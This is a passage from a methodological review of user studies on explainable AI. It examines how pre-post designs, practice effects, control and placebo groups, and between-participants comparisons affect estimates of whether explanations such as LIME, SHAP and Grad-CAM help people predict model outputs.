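- **The decision boundary method** showed a variant with a negative output, "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events." A participant would have to judge whether "teary" and "vibrant" are similar enough to "sappy" and "unique" in the network's eyes, and nothing in the explanation helps with that.
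- **The prototype** was a review that praised a first-time director for handling the "sappier elements" of a screenplay. The method singled out no important words, so participants could not tell what the two reviews had in common.

The Anchor shows the problem most clearly. Under its rule, the word is sufficient for a positive output. To predict the output for the altered review, participants needed to know whether the word was also necessary, that is, whether the output would have been different without it. Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations will have to distinguish sufficient from necessary conditions. That would help especially in the counterfactual test, where every item removes something from the original.

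### Ratings and accuracy

Hase and Bansal used only the second round of the counterfactual test to compare participants' ratings of the explanations with the accuracy of their predictions. In that round, participants rate an explanation and then make a prediction about an altered version of the same input, so each rating can be paired with a prediction. The forward test doesn't allow this pairing because participants rate explanations of some inputs and make predictions about others.

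Explanations rated 5 instead of 4 were associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. Both ranges include zero, so the ratings did not reliably predict who would answer correctly. But the ranges also leave room for a sizable relationship. At five points per step, accuracy would be about 20 points higher for explanations rated 6 than for those rated 2.

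The average ratings for whole methods also don't match the test results very well. LIME had the highest rating on both text and tabular data. Its gain was large on the tabular data (income records), where it was rated 5.36, but only one point of accuracy on the text (film reviews), where it was rated 4.78. Composite explanations had the second-highest rating on tabular data, 5.10, but added only a third of a point. Prototypes had the lowest rating on tabular data, 4.20, although they were the only method with a significant gain in the counterfactual test.

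### The same design with other models

Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023), in *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, applied the four-phase test to a program designed to find Amazon reviews that contain nothing useful about the product. They trained it only on reviews of chocolate bars. The program compresses a numerical representation of each review and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is accurate for reviews like those in the training data, so a large error marks a review as anomalous. In the test, the anomalous reviews were about other products, such as colored pencils and a gaming mouse.

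Participants studied 20 reviews with the program's outputs and predicted the outputs for 10 new ones. They then went through the 20 again with explanations and repeated the predictions. The experimenters recruited 241 students and staff at their university (the reported group sizes add up to 244) and randomly gave each person one of three kinds of explanation. The first indicated which words in the review are frequent in normal reviews of chocolate bars, or that there were none. The second listed the five most influential words according to SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the words. The third was a paragraph justifying the output, written by the language model GPT-3.

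| Explanation | People | Before | After | Change ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent words | 78 | 76.2% | 72.8% | −3.4 ± 12.7 |
| SHAP | 89 | 72.4% | 71.9% | −0.5 ± 13.8 |
| GPT-3 | 77 | 69.7% | 70.1% | +0.4 ± 14.3 |

None of the explanations helped. The standard deviations describe how much individual participants differed, so the averages are much more precise than they look. For frequent words, the average fell by 3.4 points, more than twice the standard error of about 1.4 points (12.7/√78). The explanations may therefore have done some harm, although the fall amounts to only one more wrong answer for every three people.

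The GPT-3 condition comes close to a placebo, though the experimenters don't present it as one. They told GPT-3 what the program was for, gave it a review and the program's output, and asked for an explanation. GPT-3 had no access to the program itself, so its explanations could make an output sound reasonable but couldn't draw on how the program had reached it. SHAP's word scores did come from the program's behaviour, but they were no more useful than GPT-3's explanations.

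Novoa-Paradela and colleagues suspect that some participants judged the reviews by their own standards, despite several reminders to predict the program instead. A person could score well in both rounds just by recognising reviews of chocolate bars, because the study balanced normal and anomalous reviews but not the program's correct and incorrect outputs. Afterwards, all participants ranked the three kinds of explanation by usefulness on eight further reviews. Frequent words, which had accompanied the largest fall in accuracy, came first with an average position of 1.6, followed by GPT-3 at 1.7 and SHAP at 2.1.

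Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) found a similar mismatch in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. They ran the four phases with 36 computer science students, twelve for each of three explanation methods. Because people have little idea what these detectors rely on, the experimenters paired every explained document with a test document that had a similar explanation, so that participants had a chance to reuse what they had seen.

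Even so, SHAP raised accuracy only from 75.5% to 77.8% and Anchor from 69.4% to 69.9%, and neither change was significant. With LIME, accuracy fell by 9.7 percentage points, from 74.1% to 64.4% (*p* = .006). Schoenegger and colleagues report a drop of 13.12%, which is relative to the starting accuracy. Participants nevertheless rated LIME best on all three questions about usefulness, including whether the explanation would help them predict the detector.

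A separate check may explain the fall. The experimenters mixed sentences by people and by ChatGPT into single documents and looked at which word each method ranked as most important. That word should usually come from a ChatGPT sentence if the detector labeled the document machine-written, and from a human sentence if it labeled the document human-written. This was true of SHAP's top word 69.2% of the time and LIME's 54.6%, no better than the 56.5% for random scores. LIME's list of ten words was probably easy to read and remember, which would make wrong information more harmful.

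### The case for testing people twice

People differ a great deal in how well they predict a model, and a pre-post design prevents those differences from passing for an effect of the explanations. In the study of Amazon reviews, the three groups had seen exactly the same material before the first test, yet their averages ranged from 69.7% to 76.2%. If Novoa-Paradela and colleagues had tested people only at the end, frequent words would have ranked first with 72.8% and GPT-3 last with 70.1%. The changes put them in the opposite order. (Part of the reversal may be chance, since a group that starts unusually high tends to fall back.)

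Using people as their own baseline also makes the estimate more precise. If *s* stands for the standard deviation across people and *r* for the correlation between their scores in the two rounds, then

$$s_{\text{change}}^{2}=s_{\text{pre}}^{2}+s_{\text{post}}^{2}-2r\,s_{\text{pre}}\,s_{\text{post}}$$

For the frequent-words group, the standard deviations are 13.0 before, 13.8 after and 12.7 for the change, which implies a correlation of about 0.55 between the before and after scores. People who did well the first time mostly did well again. If the two sets of scores had come from different people, the correlation would be zero and the standard deviation of the difference would be 19.0. To get an equally precise estimate from separate groups, the experimenters would have needed about 174 people in each, or nearly 350 instead of 78, which is a serious consideration for a study that pays undergraduates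 $15 an hour and tests them in person.

Repeating the test items has a similar advantage. In a ten-review test, each review is worth ten percentage points, so one harder review in the second test could hide a real benefit. Using the same reviews in both tests prevents differences in their difficulty from affecting the measured change.

Hase and Bansal conclude that, because of this matching, any improvement in the second round is "attributable only to the addition of explanations". Novoa-Paradela and colleagues repeat the claim almost word for word. Schoenegger and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that participants may also change their answers as they become more familiar with the texts, and they use the design mainly to compare explanation methods.

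## Practice effects and the control group that removes them

Hase and Bansal's participants have seen the explanations before their second round of predictions, but they have also read the 16 reviews twice, attempted every test item once and grown more tired. No group went through the same four phases without explanations, so nobody knows how much accuracy would have changed anyway. Using the same people and items in both rounds does not remove the effects of practice and fatigue, so the claim that explanations alone can account for any improvement is too strong.

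### Rival causes of a change

Participants can learn from rereading the reviews, even without LIME's weights. Between the two readings, they struggle with similar reviews in the test, so the second time they have a better idea of what to look for and might spot a pattern they missed.

People also tend to do better the second time they take a test. *Retesting in selection*, a meta-analysis of 50 studies with 134,436 participants, found that scores on cognitive ability tests rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations on retesting, and by more when both tests were identical, as they are in the four-phase design. This is only a rough guide, because job applicants have more reason to prepare for a second attempt than paid participants do. In the study of Amazon reviews, scores before the explanations had a standard deviation of about 13 points in one group, so a gain of 0.26 standard deviations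 would be about 3.4 percentage points.

Fatigue has the opposite effect to practice. In the forward test, participants read and rate 16 explanations just before the final round. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants left before finishing. Those who stayed may have guessed more often towards the end, which could hide a real benefit from the explanations.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move back towards the average on a second test, because they are partly due to luck that is unlikely to repeat. A group of three or four people, like most of Hase and Bansal's, can easily start low by chance and then seem to benefit from its explanations. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that, for each type of data and each type of test, the condition with the largest gain had started above the overall average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it. They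 also estimated each method's starting accuracy with a statistical model that moves low averages towards the overall average, which shrinks the apparent gain of a group that started low. The check is convincing for regression to the mean, but it can't detect practice effects, which would raise every group's second score wherever the group started.

In the study of Amazon reviews, the group that saw frequent words lost 3.4 points between the rounds, but it had also started 3.4 points above the average of all three groups. With a correlation of 0.55 between the rounds, one would expect regression to the mean alone to lower its score by (1 − 0.55) × 3.4, or about 1.5 points.

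Finally, the first test can change how much the explanations help people. A participant who had trouble with reviews containing "but" may look first for that word's weight in LIME's lists. The explanations would then help this participant more than an ordinary user, who hasn't just taken a test. The first test could also make the explanations less helpful, because people may be reluctant to change answers they have already given.

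### The objection to a fixed order

Colin and colleagues object that Hase and Bansal's participants always saw the same material first without explanations and then with them. They argue that learning effects from this order can heavily bias the results, and in their own experiments they assigned different people to each condition.

Those experiments show that people can improve considerably without explanations. Participants who saw only pictures and outputs scored 55.7% in the first session and 62.9% in the third on huskies and wolves, and 70.1% and 78.6% on leaves. On a third task, with two species of fox, they scored 58.8% in both the first and third sessions. These figures probably overstate the effect of practice in the four-phase test, because participants got five new pictures to learn from in each session, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants reread the same reviews.

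Even a small practice effect could make Hase and Bansal's two significant results non-significant. The confidence interval for LIME's gain on income records starts at 2.4 points, so it would include zero if practice accounted for that much of the gain. For prototypes in the counterfactual test, the interval would include zero with a practice effect of one point. Subtracting a control group's change would also widen both intervals, because the experimenters would have to estimate that change from a limited number of people.

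The objection casts much less doubt on the negative results. Practice raises the second score, so it can make useless explanations look useful, but it can't by itself hide a real benefit. In the forward test, the average change over all methods was −0.1 points. If practice raised scores by three points, the explanations must have lowered them by about three. Fatigue is a more plausible defence of the explanations, because it could have cancelled a benefit, and the most tiring phase of the forward test comes just before the final round.

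Practice might also explain why all five methods showed gains in the counterfactual test, with an average of 6.1 points. A participant who sees the same altered review a second time gets another chance to think about it, whichever explanation comes with it. But participants in the forward test also got a second attempt at every item, and their average did not rise. Practice could explain the whole difference between the tests only if it helped much more in the counterfactual test, or if something in the forward test cancelled its effect.

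A before-after comparison can be convincing if the change is very large. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants saw a record of an AI agent's behaviour, predicted its next action, read one of four kinds of explanation and predicted the action again. With the new explanation method, the odds of a correct prediction were at least four times as high as without an explanation. A fourfold increase in odds would raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, which a second attempt alone is unlikely to do. Hong and Roth also measure improvement as second-round accuracy minus first-round accuracy, so a gain of a few points on their test would be much harder to interpret.

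### Growing familiarity with machine-written text

Practice could improve participants' predictions in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, which used detectors that label a document as the work of a person or of ChatGPT. Each participant studied 18 documents and predicted one detector's output for 18 others, before and after seeing explanations. Reading this many documents may be enough to make someone better at recognising ChatGPT's style. The three detectors were right 74%, 92% and 99% of the time, so this skill also makes a person better at predicting them. Schoenegger and colleagues balanced the detectors' outputs but not their correct and incorrect answers, so participants could still improve this way.

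They admit that this growing familiarity is hard to separate from the effect of the explanations, but point out that people who inspect a detector in real life also have to look at many explanations. That makes the combined effect of explanations and familiarity worth knowing, but how much the explanations contribute remains unknown.

They also reply that the design still allows a fair comparison between explanation methods, since everyone goes through the same phases. Accuracy fell by 9.7 percentage points with LIME and rose by 2.3 with SHAP, and any practice or fatigue effect that the two groups shared cancels out of the 12-point difference. Participants who saw SHAP or Anchor explanations completed just as many rounds and did not get worse, so fatigue is a poor explanation for the fall with LIME. Accuracy with LIME also fell for all three detectors, by 7 to 11 points, although with only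 four people per detector, none of these declines is significant by itself.

The ranking does not show whether any method is better than no explanation. If people without explanations would have gained four points from familiarity, SHAP's gain of 2.3 points means it did slight harm. The ranking also holds only if the bias is equal across methods. SHAP gave a score for every word of a document, while LIME listed ten words, so the two groups had different amounts to read.

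### Subtracting a control group's change

The experimenter needs a second group to find out what would have happened without explanations. This group reads the examples, takes the first test, rereads the examples and takes the second test, but never sees an explanation. Researchers who test psychological treatments have the same problem, because many patients get better on their own. According to the textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Research*, one review of depression studies found that people on waiting lists improved by an average of 10 to 15% before treatment. In a study with only treated patients, this improvement would have looked like an effect of the treatment.

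Suppose an experimenter randomly divides participants into two groups, with these results:

| Group | First test | Second test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 62% | 72% | +10 |
| Without explanations | 62% | 68% | +6 |

Writing *E* for the scores of the group with explanations and *C* for those of the control group, the explanation gain is

$$(E_{2}-E_{1})-(C_{2}-C_{1})=(72-62)-(68-62)=4$$

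percentage points. A before-after comparison without the control group would have put it at ten.

Subtracting the control group's six-point gain assumes that practice alone would have raised the first group's accuracy by the same amount. Random assignment makes this reasonable, because the groups then differ only by chance until the first group sees the explanations. The assumption would be much less plausible if the experimenter recruited the control group from a different course, or if one group started at 62% and the other at 85%, because the higher-scoring group would have less room to improve.

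Even with random assignment, the two groups may practise differently once one of them receives explanations. Reading 16 lists of weights takes attention that the control group can spend on the reviews. If people gain six points from the weights but lose two because they reread the reviews less carefully, the measured gain is four points. That is the right figure for someone deciding whether to provide explanations, although it understates what people learned from them. The control group may also find it dull to reread 16 reviews with nothing new to read. If its members skim, they practise less, and part of the measured gain comes from the explanations keeping the other group attentive. Placebo explanations help with this by giving the control group something to read.

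A control group needs extra participants, who aren't always available. *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021) describes a plan to test explanations on a single group of automotive engineers at Bosch, with a test before and after. The researchers acknowledged that this design falls short of a true experiment, but too few engineers were available for a better one. Hase and Bansal had less reason to omit a control group. One group without explanations for each type of data could have served as the control for all five methods, which would have added two conditions to their ten.

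### Social Security and chess

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) included such groups in an experiment on American state pensions. The 189 participants saw the income, age and lifespan of fictitious people and chose the age at which each person should claim a pension to get the largest total payout. An online calculator supplied the correct ages, so participants were in effect learning to predict its output. Everyone had ten practice scenarios followed by ten test scenarios.

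During practice, a third of the participants received no explanations. Another third received placebo explanations, for instance that claiming at 70 would bring the most money, when the screen already showed 70 as the best age. The rest received what Shymanski and colleagues call actionable explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. The table shows the average error in years.

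| Explanations | Practice | Test | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 | 0.36 |
| Placebo | 3.36 | 3.05 | 0.31 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 | 0.43 |

People without explanations improved almost as much as people with actionable ones. If Shymanski and colleagues had tested only the actionable explanations, a before-after comparison would have attributed a reduction of 0.43 years to the explanations. Subtracting the control group's change leaves a reduction of 0.07 years, or less than a month.

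However, this subtraction could understate the effect of the explanations, because the practice phase is not a true first test. Participants saw an explanation after every practice scenario, so the explanations could already be helping by the second one. During practice, the actionable group's average error was 0.28 years smaller than that of the group without explanations. If that difference was due to chance, the explanations reduced the error by only 0.07 years, but if they caused all of it, their effect is the full 0.35-year difference between the two groups in the test. The data are not enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth. Testing participants on a few scenarios before they saw any explanations would have helped.

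The test results alone are also somewhat ambiguous. The actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group (*p* = .0025), but its advantage over the group without explanations was not quite significant (*p* = .0733). It earned significantly more bonus money than the group without explanations (*p* = .0362). The bonus depended on the same choices but dropped to zero for any error of four years or more, so very large errors affected it less than they affected the error measure.

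People who saw no explanations also learned from more than repeating the task. After each practice scenario, everyone saw the correct ages and the size of their own error, which teaches people much more than rereading does. The phases also differed in ways unrelated to learning. The test used new scenarios that may have been easier or harder, paid a bonus for accuracy, and no longer displayed the definitions of technical terms. These differences affected all three groups, so they make each group's reduction in error hard to interpret on its own, but they mostly cancel when one group's reduction is subtracted from another's.

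Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf experiment shows even more clearly why the first test has to come before the explanations. People who studied Grad-CAM heatmaps improved by 6.5 points, from 77.6% in the first session to 84.1% in the third, while people without heatmaps improved by 7.2 points. Comparing only these gains would suggest that the heatmaps were slightly harmful, but people with heatmaps scored more than 20 points higher in both sessions. They had already gained most of the benefit by the first test, which they took after studying five pictures with heatmaps.

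A control group's score can also fall. In an earlier study by Shymanski and colleagues, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), online workers solved chess puzzles and scored higher the fewer moves and seconds they needed. During practice, a program recommended a better move whenever someone made a mistake, and for some workers it also explained the move. They took the test without this help. The average score fell from 0.119 to 0.110 without explanations and rose from 0.126 to 0.129 with actionable explanations. Subtracting the control group's change raises the estimated gain from 0.003 to 0.012, or about a tenth of a typical score. The explanations may have prevented a decline, which a before-after comparison would miss.

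That figure may be unreliable. The practice phase was again not a true first test, and many workers dropped out or made attempts that the researchers had to discard. Without explanations, 29 people had usable practice scores and 20 had usable test scores. With actionable explanations, the numbers were 39 and 25. The averages before and after therefore describe partly different people, and if weaker players were more likely to leave one group than the other, the subtraction would include the effect of their leaving as well as any learning. Hase and Bansal avoided part of this problem by counting only items that a participant had answered in both rounds.

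### Different items and different orders

Besides subtracting the practice effect, an experimenter can reduce it by writing two versions of the test, with different reviews of similar difficulty, so that nobody sees the same item twice. Half the participants take version A first and the other half take version B first. If A is five points easier, people who start with A will appear to improve by five points too little and people who start with B by five points too much, and the two errors cancel in the average. Participants can no longer benefit from remembering particular items, though they still get used to the task and reread the examples. Using two versions adds some noise, because each person's change now depends partly on which items they happened to find hard.

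Counterbalancing applies the same idea to the conditions. Half the participants work without explanations first and then with them, and the other half do the reverse. This is possible in studies that put every participant through all the conditions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that around 30% of the studies it covers do so. A later survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), advises experimenters who run such studies to take order effects into account.

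But counterbalancing underestimates the effect of explanations when both conditions concern the same model, because people who see explanations first remember them in the second round. Suppose again that explanations add four points and practice adds six. People who start without explanations go from 62% to 72%, so they score ten points higher with explanations. People who start with explanations score 66% in the first round. If they forgot the explanations completely, they would score 68% in the second round, so they would score two points lower with explanations. The average of +10 and −2 is +4, which is correct. If they remember everything, they score 72% in the second round, and the average of +10 and −6 is +2, half the true effect.

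The experimenter can reduce this problem by using two models. Some participants study the film-review network without explanations and then the income network with them, while others study the film-review network with explanations and then the income network without. Remembering one network's behavior is of little use for predicting the other's. Participants may still learn something about reading LIME's weights or taking prediction tests in general, so some practice effect may remain.

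The order of individual examples probably matters less. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports two experiments, with 713 participants in total, in which people gave feedback on an AI model's outputs and explanations. The order of the outputs had only small effects on the quality of their feedback. Schoenegger and colleagues randomised the order of their documents anyway, which takes almost no effort.

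### The Solomon four-group design

A control group that takes both tests does not reveal whether the first test changed how people used the explanations, since everyone has taken it. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design in 1949 that does. It adds two groups that skip the first test, one with the treatment and one without. MRC CBU's *Solomon's four group design*, a short guide from a Cambridge research unit, describes the result as six sets of scores from four groups. For explanations, all four groups would read the examples twice. Continuing the invented case from above, the results might be:

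| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Tested twice, with explanations | 62% | 72% |
| Tested twice, without explanations | 62% | 68% |
| Tested once, with explanations | – | 67% |
| Tested once, without explanations | – | 65% |

Explanations raised scores by four points among people who took both tests and by two points among people who took only the second. Half of the four-point gain therefore depended on the first test, which presumably alerted people to what to look for in the explanations. Users who receive explanations with a product haven't taken such a test, so two points is the better forecast for them.

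In the two groups without explanations, people who read the examples twice but took only one test scored 65%, while the others scored 62% after a single reading. Rereading therefore accounts for three of the six points of the practice effect, and having taken the first test accounts for the other three.

The first test can also make a treatment less effective. In Solomon's experiment on teaching spelling, pupils who had taken a test beforehand benefited less from the training than pupils who had not.

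The design needs many participants because it has to estimate the difference between two gains. In the invented case, that difference is two points, half the size of the gain among people who took both tests. If the experimenter compares only the final scores, the standard error of the difference is also about 40% larger than that of the gain. An experiment that needs 100 people per group to detect the four-point gain would therefore need about 800 per group, or 3,200 in all, to detect the two-point difference with the same reliability. If the only worry is that the first test might distort the effect of the explanations, leaving that test out and comparing separate groups on a single test requires far fewer people.

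## Separate groups with and without explanations

Colin and colleagues compared separate groups instead of giving a first test. Each participant joined only one of eight conditions. A baseline group studied pictures and the classifier's outputs. Six groups also got heatmaps, made with a different method for each group, and a placebo group got heatmaps unrelated to the classifier.

In a smaller, earlier experiment that also used separate groups, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. With each photograph, participants saw 12 similar pictures and the network's results on them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of those pictures. The group with heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for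 the group without them (*p* = .045). The difference is less than one photograph in 14, and Alqaraawi and colleagues call the help "very limited".

They also varied whether people saw the network's numerical scores. A quarter of the participants got both heatmaps and scores, a quarter got neither, and the rest got one of the two. The comparisons for heatmaps and for scores each used all 64 people, so testing the scores as well didn't require more participants.

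### Three rounds of studying and predicting

In Colin and colleagues' experiments, a participant in the Grad-CAM condition went through these steps:

1. Study five pictures, each with the classifier's output and a heatmap.
2. Predict the output for seven new pictures without heatmaps.
3. Repeat both steps twice more with new pictures.

Participants in the heatmap group studied 15 pictures and made 21 predictions in about five to eight minutes. The baseline group did the same without heatmaps.

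Hase and Bansal showed people the true label of every example. Colin and colleagues left the labels out because they "serve no purpose and can bias participants". Labels can lead people to think about whether the classifier is right, or teach them to tell huskies from wolves, when the experiment is meant to test whether they can predict the classifier's output. However, an engineer debugging a classifier normally has the labels, so the test withholds information that this kind of user could learn from.

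Participants could look back at the earlier examples while making their predictions, so forgetting is a less likely reason for a low score than in Hase and Bansal's study. Looking back can't reveal the answer, because the earlier examples are different pictures.

In the task with huskies and wolves, the experimenters balanced the pictures so that the classifier was right on half of them. They did the same in a third task, in which a network trained on ImageNet, a large picture collection, had to tell kit foxes from red foxes. They didn't balance the leaf pictures because they assumed that online workers know no botany.

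Of the 1,150 participants, 723 remained after the experimenters filtered out those who were uncooperative. This left 242 for huskies and wolves, 240 for leaves and 241 for foxes, or about 30 per condition. Losing more than a third of the participants is a concern when an experiment compares separate groups. If people drop out or fail a check after joining a condition, a dull condition may lose different kinds of people than an engaging one, which would make the remaining groups no longer comparable.

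### Utility-K

To score an explanation method, Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy of people who studied *K* examples with explanations by the accuracy of people who studied *K* examples without them:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's output for a test picture *x*, and ψ(*x*) is a person's prediction of it. The zero means that the people whose predictions are in the denominator saw no explanations, though they did study examples. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a score below 1 means people did worse with them.

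For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, the calculation is:

| Examples studied | Baseline | Grad-CAM | Utility-*K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.7% | 77.6% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 66.2% | 85.7% | 1.29 |
| 15 | 62.9% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

Colin and colleagues combine the rounds into one utility score, which they define as the area under the curve of Utility-*K* as *K* increases. Their published score for Grad-CAM, 1.34, matches the plain average of the three ratios. So people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps made about a third more correct predictions than people who had studied the pictures alone, a difference of about 21 percentage points in average accuracy.

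### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The table gives the utility scores for all three tasks. An asterisk marks a method whose group did significantly better than the baseline group after correcting for the large number of comparisons.

| Heatmaps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
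| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The clearest benefit was on huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background. Participants' condition significantly affected their scores (*F*(7, 234) = 9.19, *p* < .001) and accounted for about 9% of the variation. Grad-CAM (*p* < .001), Occlusion (*p* = .01) and SmoothGrad (*p* = .034) each beat the baseline.

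On leaves, the effect was also significant (*F*(7, 232) = 4.29, *p* < .001) but accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Only Saliency (*p* = .004), SmoothGrad (*p* = .007) and Integrated Gradients (*p* = .03) beat the baseline. Saliency had been one of the two weakest methods on huskies and wolves, while Grad-CAM, the best method there, no longer had a significant advantage. An experimenter who used only one of these tasks would therefore have recommended the wrong method for the other.

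On foxes, no method scored above the baseline, and the differences between conditions were not significant (*F*(7, 233) = 1.26).

### Whether a wrong explanation is worse than none

From the scores of the placebo group, whose heatmaps marked the eye-catching parts of each picture, Colin and colleagues conclude that "giving a wrong explanation is worse than giving no explanations at all". The average accuracy over the three rounds gives only weak support for this:

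| Task | Baseline | Placebo | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | −3.0 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | +1.6 |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | −3.8 |

The placebo group did worse than the baseline group on two tasks and slightly better on the third. With 30 people giving 21 answers each, chance in individual answers would give each difference a standard error of 2.4 to 2.8 points even if everyone in a group were equally good at the task. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy was 1.8 points lower with the placebo, with a standard error of at least 1.5. Colin and colleagues don't report a test of this difference, and these figures are compatible with no effect.

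Most of the placebo group's deficit on foxes comes from the last round, when it scored 48.5% and the baseline group scored 58.8%. The placebo group was ahead in the first round. Three of the six real methods also had lower utility scores on foxes than the placebo did, so the result is hard to attribute to the placebo heatmaps being wrong.

A placebo explanation can also mislead people rather than simply give them no information. A husky probably stands out more than the snow behind it, so a placebo heatmap would often direct people to the animal when the classifier was using the background. In a picture of a leaf, the parts that stand out might well be veins and edges, which could be useful places to look. The same placebo may therefore have harmed predictions in the husky task but not in the leaf task, which would fit the results, although chance could also explain them.

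Shymanski and colleagues distinguish placebo explanations from random, misleading and false ones, which they regard as generally a poor baseline. Their own placebo explanations of pension decisions only restated what people already knew. People who read them made errors 0.18 years larger, on average, than people who read no explanation. In an equivalence test, the two groups' errors were the same to within half a year (*p* = .036). This margin is generous, because the real explanations reduced the error by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation. A placebo that increased the error by 0.35 years would still have been within the margin.

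The choice of control group can determine whether explanations seem to work. In the pension experiment, real explanations significantly reduced errors only in comparison with the placebo. In the chess experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, scores on the test puzzles were also significantly higher with real explanations than with placebo ones, but not significantly higher than with none. If a placebo slightly harms performance, comparing real explanations only with the placebo exaggerates their benefit. An experiment with room for only one control group should give that group no explanations, because most people deciding whether to provide explanations are choosing between real ones and none.

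### Why the heatmaps failed on foxes

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps didn't help with the foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier used but not what it detected there. This hardly matters when the highlighted part is snow, but it would matter if the heatmaps for both kinds of fox highlighted the ears.

To test this idea, the experimenters cut out the regions that each method marked as most important and used a program that approximates human judgements of similarity to measure how alike these regions looked in the two classes. The heatmaps had helped less when the regions were more alike. On foxes, the regions were very similar for every method.

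This is suggestive, but there were only three tasks, and they also differed in other ways that could explain the failure. For example, the fox network had learned to distinguish a thousand classes, and a person may not be able to work out from 15 pictures when it confuses two of them.

*CRAFT* (2022), a later paper, offers a more direct test of whether people only needed to be told what the classifier was looking at. It describes a technique for finding visual patterns that recur inside a network, such as a texture or part of an object. People see fragments of pictures that show what each pattern looks like, and maps that show where it appears. The technique's utility was 1.53 on huskies and wolves, where participants in the second round predicted 97.3% of outputs correctly. On leaves it scored 1.15, a little above the best heatmaps. On foxes it scored 0.87, lower than any of the heatmaps.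 This counts against the idea that people only needed to know what the classifier was looking at, although the patterns may have been too coarse to capture what separates the foxes.

### Faithfulness and usefulness

Researchers usually compare heatmap methods without participants, by calculating how faithful the heatmaps are to the classifier. A common measure, Deletion, removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and records how quickly the classifier's score for its chosen class falls. A steep fall suggests that the heatmap marked the pixels that mattered.

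Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness did not predict utility, although a useful explanation would seem to need it. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. Low faithfulness also did not explain why heatmaps failed to help on the fox task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds two other measures of faithfulness to the same comparison, and they predicted utility no better.

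Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, found a similar mismatch. They randomly assigned graduates in information technology to heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, and analysed data from 166 of them. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three pictures of one class with heatmaps. They then estimated how often the classifier recognises that class and predicted which of six further pictures it would get right.

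Guided Backpropagation was the best method on four of seven mathematical measures, but people made the best estimates with Grad-CAM. They were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. Better scores on Deletion went with better estimates in two of the three groups. However, for several other measures the relationship was reversed. For example, people who used Guided Backpropagation or LIME made worse estimates when the heatmaps scored as more concise on one measure.

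Kares and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so they could rank the three methods but couldn't show that even Grad-CAM was better than no heatmap. People who used Grad-CAM still got 37% of their predictions about individual pictures wrong.

### What separate groups gain and what they cost

In a between-participants design, each person works either with or without explanations, so nothing carries over from one condition to the other. If each person does both, carry-over can bias the estimated effect, even when half of them do so in the opposite order. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that combining the two orders gives the correct average effect only if the average carry-over is the same in both.

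The size of the error is easy to work out when the two orders have equal numbers of people. Suppose that seeing explanations first raises a person's later score without them by *c*₁ points, and that working without explanations first raises the later score with them by *c*₂ points, in both cases beyond ordinary practice. The comparison is then off by

$$\frac{c_2-c_1}{2}$$

points. In the earlier case of people who remember everything from explanations worth four points, *c*₁ is 4 and *c*₂ is 0, which accounts for the two missing points. It is hard to see how the carry-over could be equal when explanations are supposed to teach people something lasting. The better the explanations work, the worse this problem gets.

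With separate groups, researchers can also add a new method later. The CRAFT experiments used new participants and compared their scores with the accuracies Colin and colleagues had published for the baseline and the heatmaps. Testing one method on one task costs about $50.

But participants recruited later are not a random half of the same pool. The workers available on a website change, and a more attentive group would make a new method look better. This can't plausibly explain CRAFT's 33-point advantage over the baseline on huskies and wolves, but it could easily explain CRAFT's lead of about one point over SmoothGrad on leaves. Running a new baseline group alongside the new method would remove this doubt and cost about $50 more per task.

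The main drawback of this design is lower precision, because differences between people add noise to the comparison. Colin and colleagues' groups of 30 were large enough to detect Grad-CAM's 21-point gain but far too small to reliably detect a gain of three or four points. The lack of significant results for Grad-CAM on leaves therefore doesn't show that it failed there, and average accuracy with it was about seven points above the baseline.

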